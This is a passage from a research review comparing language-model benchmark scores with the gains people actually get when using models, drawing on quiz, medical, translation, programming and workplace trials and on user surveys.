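| Model | Quiz answers correct | Crossword letters correct | Helpfulness in the crossword (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 63% | 3.14 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 56% | 2.20 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 47% | 2.27 |
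| Davinci | 48% | 55% | 1.92 |

People did best with TextDavinci in both tasks, but the other three models were harder to rank. TextBabbage's users filled in the fewest correct letters but found it about as helpful as Jumbo's users found Jumbo. Lee and colleagues suspect this was partly because of fluent, confident mistakes. When someone asked who won the 2018 World Cup, for example, TextBabbage answered the United States.

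On some quiz subjects, the models ranked differently when people used them than when they answered alone. On nutrition, TextBabbage had the lowest accuracy alone, but its users tied for the highest. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, but Jumbo's users did better than Davinci's. Each subject had only six questions, so chance could explain either result.

The summary task is closest to the product team's decision. Thirty-nine people corrected one-sentence summaries of news articles, and separate raters judged the uncorrected versions. The raters found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's, and rated TextBabbage's slightly more relevant. But the editors changed about 16 words per summary for TextBabbage and 12 for TextDavinci, and they found TextDavinci more helpful. TextBabbage copied much longer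 stretches of the article, which tends to keep a summary accurate but may not make editors prefer it.

The application also showed each model the summaries that the person had already corrected. Over a session of ten articles, people had to edit TextDavinci's summaries less and less, and TextBabbage's more. A benchmark that scores each summary separately can't detect this kind of improvement. But the result comes from only 20 sessions per model, and the same person could take part in several.

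### How a 25-point gap became 9 points

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) repeated the quiz on a much larger scale. They chose 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The 650 participants in the full study each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot whose name they didn't know, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The published data, which include two pilot studies, contain 7,336 conversations.

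The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the half of participants who could use the chatbot straight away. The other half had to try each question themselves first. Scores without a chatbot differ between the two models because different people used each model.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People without it | People with it | Llama alone | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
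| Elementary maths | 99 | 78 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
| High school maths | 85 | 41 | 70 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| College maths | 73 | 28 | 52 | 41 | 40 | 46 |
| Physics | 97 | 55 | 84 | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 73 | 79 | 49 | 79 | 72 |

When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 points more accurate than Llama. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, those with GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than those with Llama. The gap was only 5 points among people who tried the question first.

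These figures slightly understate how useful GPT-4o was, because the people who got Llama happened to be better at the questions already. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's users went from 55.0% without the chatbot to 75.4% with it, a gain of about 20 points. Llama's users went from 58.2% to 66.6%, a gain of about 8. The difference in usefulness is therefore about 12 points rather than 9. That is still only half the gap between the models alone, but by this measure GPT-4o helped people more than twice as much as Llama did.

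The way researchers test a model alone also strongly affects how closely its score matches the accuracy of people using it. Many leaderboards accept only a single letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question, so the model can't write out its working. When Chang and colleagues tested models this way, after giving them five example questions, the scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The average difference fell to 10 points when they let the models answer freely and used GPT-4o to pick out the final answer. On high school maths, GPT-4o scored 49% with letters only and 85% with free text, while people using it scored 70%.

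Even the model's free-text accuracy on a question was a poor guide to whether people using the model would get it right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. Having only a few people per question explains only a little of the shortfall, because the same amount of data would have given a correlation of about 0.9 if people's answers had simply followed the model's free-text accuracy. The correlation between free-text accuracy and how much the chatbot improved people's answers was even lower, at about 0.27.

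### What people leave out and what they catch

GPT-4o also classified the conversations, and only 34% went as a benchmark assumes, with the person typing nearly the whole question, the model answering it and the person submitting that answer. Two opposing effects explain most of the difference between the models' scores and people's.

First, people leave out information. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which someone using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though the model had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer and the person ignored or misread it. In the rest, it gave no clear answer (43%) or a wrong one (21%), usually because the person had asked a slightly different question, for example by omitting a number from a maths problem.

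Second, people catch the model's mistakes or steer it away from them. On some questions, a model working alone was right in fewer than 10% of its attempts, but people using it still chose the correct answer. In nearly half of these conversations, the way the person asked led the model to the right answer. In others, the person picked the right option even though the model never gave it, which happened more often with Llama.

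The gap between models narrows when people use them. Incomplete questions can turn more of a stronger model's correct answers into wrong ones, while people have more mistakes to correct in a weaker model's answers. With GPT-4o, people scored lower than the model alone on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With Llama, they scored lower on 39% and higher on 44%.

The chatbots helped far more often than they did harm. Among people who answered before consulting one, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong. For a person who would get a share a of the questions right alone, those rates give a final accuracy of

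$$0.90\,a + 0.54\,(1-a)$$

Someone who starts at 50% would therefore reach 72%, while someone who starts at 90% would drop to about 86%. Someone who starts at about 84% would neither gain nor lose. Experts are probably better at rejecting bad answers, so this exaggerates the risk to them, but it shows why the same assistant can be very useful to a beginner and nearly useless to someone who already knows the subject.

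The experiment probably overstates how much information people leave out, because the website did not let them copy and paste the question. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind and no text to copy. That seems realistic for someone wondering about a rash, but not for someone who can paste in a whole letter from the tax office.

These results suggest that small benchmark gains are likely to be even smaller in use. If a two-point gain in accuracy shrank in the same proportion as the gap between GPT-4o and Llama, which fell from 25 points to 9, it would raise users' accuracy by about 0.7 points. Detecting that reliably would take nearly 60,000 answers with each model, assuming that people are right about three quarters of the time. Chang and colleagues' first pilot, with 100 people, also included the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They found no significant difference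 in accuracy between its users and GPT-4o's, so they dropped it from the full study. A pilot of that size could easily have missed a real difference.

### Finding answers in a flight manual

*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Leiden University in which people did a common work task, finding answers in a long document, and could check what the assistant told them. The analysis covered 112 people, who answered nine questions about a 406-page flight manual, such as what a pilot should do if a door opens in flight. Each person had the manual and an assistant based on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters.

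The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes its answer from passages found by a search program. The program had divided the manual into 2,497 pieces, and for each question it gave the model the five most similar pieces. All three models used the same search program.

At every model size, people with access to the assistant scored significantly higher than the assistant did when given each question once, word for word. Many participants also began by pasting in the question. When that failed, they split the question into parts, gave the assistant a passage they had looked up, or worked backwards from the answer options. Participants relied on the assistant alone for 66% of their answers and combined it with the manual for another 25%.

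In *ChatBench*, by contrast, people usually did worse than GPT-4o alone, but the circumstances were very different. People in the Leiden trial could copy the question, see the passages behind each answer, and check the manual. The assistant alone was also at a disadvantage, because its search program sometimes missed the relevant page and it couldn't try again. The trial had no group working without an assistant, so it shows that people did better than the assistant alone, but not how much the assistant helped them.

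People with the 3-billion-parameter model did significantly worse than the others. People with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models did not differ significantly, although the larger model had done better when tested without people. Each model had only 37 or 38 users, so the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation. The results are reasonable evidence that the 70-billion-parameter model had no large advantage, but not that the two were equally good. An organisation that has to keep its documents on its own computers might still choose the smaller one, since it is much cheaper to run.

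People's satisfaction barely followed their accuracy. On a questionnaire about matters such as reliability and ease of use, the average scores were 7.0 for the smallest model, 4.4 for the middle one and 7.7 for the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest models was significant. People gave the smallest model a higher average score than the middle one, although they had answered fewer questions correctly with it. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they had to judge the models mostly by how the conversation felt. Most users of commercial assistants have to do the same.

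Many people got one question wrong whichever model they used. It asked how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate, which means a turn of 180°. The assistant often gave the time for 360°, and people copied that figure even when they saw a passage that clearly described a 360° turn. A larger model might have detected the ambiguity, but people could also have caught the error by checking the passage on the screen.

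### Medical advice for the public

Bean and other researchers, led by the University of Oxford's Internet Institute, found a much larger gap between models and their users in a trial of medical advice. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain (The Express Tribune, 2026). They randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group without a chatbot.

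*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that three large language models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* adds that only about 45% of these users chose the right course of action, such as whether to call an ambulance. On both measures, they did no better than the control group, whose members mostly used internet search.

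The chatbots therefore didn't help people on these two measures, despite near-perfect accuracy when tested alone. A better model could have raised the 94.9% by at most about five points. A benchmark of medical knowledge can't show where the other 60 points were lost between the scenario and the person's final answer.

The participants were not ill. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully because they can feel them, or less well if they are frightened or confused. In either case, the experiment is strong evidence about the difference between models and users, because both worked from the same scenarios.

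People with medical training seem to lose much less. In a randomised trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students probably knew which findings to mention and could tell whether a suggestion fitted the case. The cases and models differed from those in the Oxford trial, so the contrast can't be attributed to training alone, but the result does show that a model's medical knowledge can help users who are able to draw on it.

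### Losses over several turns

An assistant should be able to combine details that a user gives over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether 15 models could do this. They split each of 600 benchmark instructions into several short statements. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user and decided which statement to reveal next.

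Across six tasks, the models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Scores barely fell when the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, so the wording did not cause the drop. Two of the six are classic NLP tasks. GPT-4.1's score fell from 54.6 to 28.6 on describing a table in a sentence (scored with BLEU) and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summarising a set of documents.

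Laban and colleagues had each model attempt every instruction ten times in each format, so they could separate ability from consistency. They defined aptitude as a model's score in its better attempts (the 90th percentile), and unreliability as the gap between that score and the 10th percentile. Over several turns, aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended largely on chance.

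The models tended to guess at missing details and offer a full solution too early, then kept parts of that solution when later messages contradicted it. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause this. Repeating all the earlier details in each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, but it scored 90.9 when one message contained all the details. Someone whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore get better results by starting a new one with all the details in the first message.

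Strong models lost about the same share of their score as weak ones, so the gap in points narrowed. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4.1 led Llama 3.1 8B by about 33 points with complete instructions and by about 25 when the instructions came in pieces. GPT-4.1 still scored about twice as high, so in this experiment the benchmark ranking remained a good guide to which model would do better in conversation.

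The experiment used a simulated user instead of real people. Laban and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the problem, because the simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed and never went off topic. But it also revealed one fact at a time, which few people would do, and never objected to a bad answer, so the experiment includes the harm from incomplete requests but not the benefit of users catching errors.

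Simulated users can also mislead by making too few mistakes. When Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play the participants in their quiz, it got far more questions right than the real people did. For conversations with GPT-4o, simulated and real accuracy on each question had a correlation of 0.41, lower than the 0.49 from testing the model alone. Training the simulator further on the real conversations raised the correlation to 0.63. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend simulated users for quick comparisons during development but not as a substitute for real participants before release, since they tend to lack people's biases, tiredness and variety.

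Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse in multi-turn conversations because they misjudge what the user means, not because they lack the ability. They report a method that recovers much of the lost performance. If they are right, developers may not need a more capable model to improve multi-turn conversations.

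### Which findings apply to newer models

Every model that real people used in the experiments above dates from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models in Laban and colleagues' test are from 2025. Most of these models are old by late 2026, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

The findings about a model's mistakes depend most on which model is used. A current model should very rarely tell anyone that the United States won the World Cup, and it would answer almost all of the *ChatBench* questions correctly if given them in full. Users improved on Llama by correcting its errors, but a current model would leave them few to correct, so that improvement would mostly disappear. People working with a nearly perfect model can match it or do worse. The losses over several turns also depend on the model, because a developer can train it to wait for missing details or ask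 for them, as Suh and colleagues did with realistic simulated users.

Other findings depend on how users behave and should change more slowly. People will still leave out facts they don't know are relevant, stop reading before the end, or misread a correct answer, as they did with the 360° turn. When they can't check the result, they will also still judge an assistant by how the conversation felt.

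In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic find out what a person has left out. Doctors wrote four cases that begin with a vague message, such as one from a person who has been vomiting and suspects food poisoning. The person reveals only later that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, which could mean a life-threatening emergency. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that this happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue the text in front of it, but not to notice what is missing.

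The models did better when danger was obvious. All three answered a message about chest pain with warnings and questions, and across the cases they corrected 8 of the 9 risky plans that patients mentioned, such as going to sleep and waiting. The test used scripted or simulated patients and only four cases, each run once, so it can't show how many real patients would come to harm.

Results from health tests of a model alone also depend on how researchers ask the question. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, in which the assistant responded to more than half of the emergencies with advice to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer models with different wordings and answer formats but the same medical facts, and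 attributes such failures partly to the format. As with the letter-only quiz, a low score may partly reflect an answer format that no user would ask for.

Hua and colleagues also gave the models a short standing instruction to ask the most important questions first, challenge risky plans and finish with a summary for a doctor. First replies with premature advice fell from nine to zero, and ten of the twelve conversations included a summary, up from none. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. A developer could add such an instruction without retraining the model, and a test of medical knowledge would not measure its effect.

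## Trials of professional work with stronger and weaker models

Professionals may make better use of a model than the quiz participants did, as the medical students seemed to. Many trials have tested AI at work, but most compared one model with no model, so they don't show how much more a better model would help.

Trials that take AI away from people are also becoming harder to run. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. When it repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, ten of the same developers took about 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). METR considers the new result unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers would not take part if they had to do half of their work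 without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work on which AI helps most. A trial that compares two models does not require anyone to work without AI.

### Translators

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to a control group without one. The models' training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, varied by a factor of just over 100. Each person translated a short text from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic without help, then five more under the assigned condition. The texts included a speech about a bad harvest and a passage of fiction. Three experienced translators graded every translation out of 7, and each grade of 6 or higher earned a $2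 bonus.

People without a model took about 10 minutes per text, and people with one took just under seven on average. Among those with a model, each tenfold increase in compute saved 51 seconds per text, or 12.3%. Grades rose by a quarter of a point, so people weren't simply trading quality for speed. Earnings per minute, which combine speed and bonuses, rose by 16.1%.

The relationship was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, so the saving from an upgrade is

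$$\text{seconds saved per text} = 51 \times \log_{10}\frac{\text{compute of the new model}}{\text{compute of the old model}}$$

If the new model used three times as much compute, a translator would save about 24 seconds per text (51 × 0.477). Someone who translates 40 such texts a day would save 16 minutes, or 34 minutes with ten times as much compute.

This trial uses compute as a proxy for benchmark scores. Models with more compute usually score higher, but the trial can't show how many seconds a two-point gain saves, and the formula doesn't cover score gains that come without extra compute. A tenfold increase in compute saved roughly the same proportion of time as three or four extra BLEU points saved the post-editors in the earlier experiment.

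The 95% interval for the 51 seconds, calculated from the standard error, is about 20 to 82. It may be too narrow, because Merali does not mention adjusting for each translator having contributed several texts. Translators who had been slow on the first text saved about 90 seconds per tenfold increase, while the fast ones saved about 21, which could be due to chance. An agency with highly skilled staff might therefore notice little difference after an upgrade.

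### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks that took about 26 minutes, such as correcting a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should open a factory in Greece. The base payment was $15, with another $15 for work that expert graders scored at least 5 out of 7.

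| Effect of ten times more compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | −12.3% | −6% (not significant) |
| Grade, out of 7 | +0.25 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +$0.19 | +$0.22 (not significant) |

The second grade figure leaves out tasks that required other software, such as making a Gantt chart in a spreadsheet.

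Merali's main result is that each year of progress in models cut the time per task by 8%, which is statistically significant. But this calculation includes the control group and treats its members as if they had used a model from November 2022, so it mixes the benefit of having any model with the benefit of having a newer one. The 6% reduction per tenfold increase in compute comes only from people who had a model, so it is more relevant to a buyer choosing between two models. Its 95% interval runs from about 16% less time to about 6% more, which is compatible with both the translators' result and no benefit.

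In Merali's trial, people with a model averaged about 4.3 out of 7 for quality whether the model was weak or strong, compared with 3.5 for people without one. Merali also had graders mark answers that the models produced alone. These improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People improved on the weak models' answers, which would have scored less than 4, but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced alone. Submitting the strongest models' answers unchanged would usually have earned them the bonus.

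This experiment was large enough to rule out people gaining as much in quality as the models did. The interval for people with a model runs from a loss of 0.33 points to a gain of 0.27 per tenfold increase, well short of half a point. Merali attributes this to people working to their own standard and stopping when they reach it. They may also have given the model only part of the task, as people did in the quiz experiments, or rewritten good passages because they couldn't tell they were good.

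Having some model did help, with grades about 0.6 points higher than in the control group. Merali reports that earnings per minute before bonuses rose by 81%, but that figure divides the gain by the constant term of a regression with controls. The unadjusted gain is 50% of the control group's simple average. Some of the gain probably came from people who finished very quickly, since the average time per task fell by only about 100 seconds out of 1,600, which could be chance.

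### Programmers

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether people work faster with models that have higher benchmark scores. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some had no model, and others had one that either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers picked models with clearly different scores on HumanEval, the programming benchmark that also appeared in the training experiments. The models couldn't see the task description, so participants had to explain what they wanted.

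People without a model spent an average of 400 seconds per task. The table compares the three kinds of model that the researchers assigned at random, in order of HumanEval score, lowest first.

| Model | Change in time per task | Code suggestions accepted | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

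People worked faster with the higher-scoring models, but not in proportion to the scores. In the chat version, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama 7B, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. The intervals around these speed gains are wide (3–39% and −11% to 25%), so the second gain could have been as large as the first. Mozannar and colleagues later added a GPT-4o group, which was no faster than the GPT-3.5 group, but they recruited it separately, which makes the comparison weaker. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

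People's preferences poorly predicted which model saved them time. They accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and rated it the least helpful, although they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama 7B, which saved them no time. CodeLlama 34B's chat version took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the others, and people complained that the model's code suggestions ignored what they had already written.

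The benefit also depended on the task. With a model, people were 26% faster at rearranging data and 17% faster at editing existing code, but 11% slower at algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval itself. These differences are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to assume that a model helps most with the kind of task developers test it on.

### A pilot with newer models

All the models in those three trials are now old. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with much newer ones. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same language-model training script run faster.

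People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain is much larger than in Merali's trials, and it came from replacing one capable model with another. If a speed-up this large held for ordinary work, a company would have a strong reason to upgrade.

However, the result comes from a pilot with a single task, and that task suits AI well. Running the script shows immediately whether a change made it faster, so a person and a model can try many ideas and keep only those that work. With a strategy report or a difficult email, they would have to judge which draft was better, and Merali's participants seem to have lost the benefit of the stronger models at that step.

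### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Work that passes an automated check isn't always finished. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and a program runs the project's tests to see whether the change works. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code also has to approve it.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review changes by five models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement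 than by the benchmark.

Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Such problems are often easy to fix, but the models had only one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't have met the maintainers' standards.

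For a buyer, the differences between models matter more than the average gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers approved hardly any more of Opus 4's changes. They rejected many of the additional passing changes for poor code quality, even though the code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on only three more problems, and mostly improved code quality. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have thought the first upgrade mattered more.

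Maintainers approved more changes from newer models. Their approval rate seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time. The newest model in the study is from 2025, and later ones may write cleaner code.

OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may also reject a different but correct solution. METR looked for such cases and found only one among 27 problems.

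### Laboratory novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether high scores on biology benchmarks lead to better practical results. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without them.

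The models may still have helped somewhat. More people succeeded with models than without on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The estimate from all the tasks combined was that a person with models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

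The trial was designed for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence against a moderate one. Everyone in the group with models could use the same ones, so the trial also can't show how much a better model would have added.

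### The cost of checking and correcting

People spend some of the time a model saves on reading and correcting its work. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) examined conversations in which people worked with an assistant on travel plans, data analysis, research summaries and charts. They measured the user's effort by counting the tokens the person wrote plus half of those the assistant wrote, since reading is faster than writing. An LLM judge scored the finished work. Among travel plans that received the top score, effort ranged from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a factor of about 70.

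Longer sessions were associated with better research summaries but worse charts. In the quarter of sessions with the best quality for their cost, people had to correct a misunderstanding an average of 0.22 times per session, compared with 0.83 in the worst quarter. Part of this gap comes from how the measure is defined, because expensive sessions are longer and leave more room for corrections. The data are also observational, so hard requests could have caused both the extra corrections and the low quality.

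Among sessions of equal quality, users rated those that took more interaction reliably lower on only one of six questions, general satisfaction. People who made charts were more confident in their result when it had taken more interaction, even though it was no better.

To see how checking limits the value of an upgrade, suppose that requesting a report and checking it takes s minutes, that a share p of the reports are good enough, and that correcting a bad one takes r minutes. The average time is

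$$T = s + (1-p)\,r$$

If asking and checking take 20 minutes (s), a wrong report adds 40 minutes (r), and the model gets 60% of reports right, the average is 36 minutes per report. A better model that gets 70% right lowers the average to 32 minutes, a saving of 11%. Even a perfect model would leave the 20 minutes of asking and checking. If the better model writes longer reports that take four more minutes to check, it saves no time.

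In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that programmers became more productive, but their firms' software output did not rise by as much. After firms adopted coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A model whose code needs less correction could therefore be worth more to such a firm than one that writes more code, even if both have the same benchmark score.

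### How this work differs from everyday chat

The translation trial is some of the best evidence that better models help people. It used paid professionals, random assignment and independent graders, and both speed and quality improved. Together with METR's pilot, it strongly suggests that at least some gains in model ability reach users.

But translators and programmers can check a chat assistant's work more easily than most people who use one. A translator knows both languages and can compare the translation with the original, and a programmer can run the code, but someone who asks for career advice has no similar way to check it. Translators and programmers can also give the model most of what it needs by pasting in a text or a file, and they know when the job is done.

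The tasks Merali gave consultants and managers are closer to what people ask chat assistants to do, since many involved writing, analysis and advice. In that trial, the benefit of a stronger model was small and uncertain. The participants were experienced in their field and had money at stake, unlike most people who ask a chatbot to improve a letter.

Everyday users could gain more than professionals in one respect. The slower translators benefited most from stronger models, and a person writing a first complaint to a landlord is probably more like them than like the fast ones. But that person is less able than a professional would be to tell whether the letter gets the law right. Saving 12% of the time may also matter much less to someone who writes one such letter a year than whether the letter gets the deposit back.

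## What happens in deployed products

The translators and programmers in those trials used models that researchers had picked and set up. Most people open an app and get whatever its developer has built around the model. Surveys and usage records cover far more of these people than any experiment does, but the records are hard to interpret because people choose their own assistants.

### The same questions through the API and the chat window

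In spring 2026, Wang and colleagues at Stanford University sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat window. They used shortened versions of six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, along with tests of social bias, flattery and factual knowledge. All seven systems scored lower in the chat window, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, with an average drop of 3.4 points.

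For comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark through the API. Switching between the API and the chat window can therefore change a model's score about as much as a new version does. It can also change which model scores higher. On the test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%).

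Across the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between the systems' API scores and their chat scores averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. The earlier formula explains why rankings of similar models are fragile, and with only seven systems, any correlation below about 0.79 could be due to chance. Testing twice through the API alone might also have reordered systems a point apart. The MMLU result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of chat windows in particular, but a good reason not to choose an assistant based on a one-point lead.

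To make the comparison fair, the researchers opened a new chat in a fresh browser for every question, turned off memory and personalisation, and submitted both versions within seconds of each other. They also switched off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search. Then they tried to make the API behave like the chat window. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent between attempts as the chat window's, but the average size of the accuracy gap, in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness of the responses made no significant difference, and changing the amount of reasoning made very little.

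The main limitation is that companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may come from a different version and not from anything the product adds. The cause matters little to users, who get the lower-scoring answers either way, but without knowing it, nobody outside the companies can say what would fix the problem.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of web search in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, three times each, through ChatGPT's website and through the API. Without search, the website was less accurate than the API by 2.8 points on bias and 2.6 points on safety, though only the safety difference was statistically significant. With search, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 88.5% to 80.6% through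 the API and from 85.9% to 84.4% on the website, which left the website more accurate. These questions don't need up-to-date information, so the result isn't evidence against using search for questions that do, such as tomorrow's train times.

Some differences between the API and the website don't appear in accuracy scores. Without search, 39.1% of the API's responses to the safety questions gave the chosen option with no explanation, compared with 1.5% of the website's. With search, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's and the website's answers, so testing the API's citations reveals very little about the pages a ChatGPT user will see.

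The product team would use the new model through the API and build its own assistant on it, so the supplier's API scores are closer to what the team will get than scores from the supplier's chat app. But the team's system prompt, filters and search tool will also change the responses, and it can measure the effect by running a few hundred test questions through its finished product.

### What users say in surveys

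If benchmark gains make assistants more useful, people might be more satisfied with the assistants that score higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, Claude averaged 3.80, ChatGPT and DeepSeek 3.78, and Gemini 3.51. Meta's Llama had the lowest average, 2.95. The top three were statistically indistinguishable, but only 45 people rated Claude and 139 rated ChatGPT, so the true difference between those two could be about a third of a point in either direction.

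Overall satisfaction can also hide differences that matter for particular work. For technical tasks, users gave Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19, a significant difference.

Which assistant people had used first was more strongly related to their satisfaction than which assistant they were rating. Those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point difference is larger than the one between the highest- and lowest-rated assistants. Awan and colleagues attribute the difference to habit and first impressions, although people who started with another assistant may also have had needs that ChatGPT met less well. Paying subscribers were not significantly more satisfied with ChatGPT than free users (3.87 and 3.72), even though paid plans usually offer more access to stronger models.

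MeasuringU, a research company, asks people whether a product is easy to use and whether its features meet their needs, and combines the answers into a score out of 100. In *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, Lewis and Sauro (2025) report scores of 84.5 for Gemini, 81.5 for ChatGPT and 77.3 for Claude from 153 users in the United States. Only the difference between Gemini and Claude was statistically significant. The ratings came from rather different groups of people. Claude's users were the most experienced with technology, ticking an average of 7.0 items on a ten-item list of technical activities, compared with 4.7 for ChatGPT's users.

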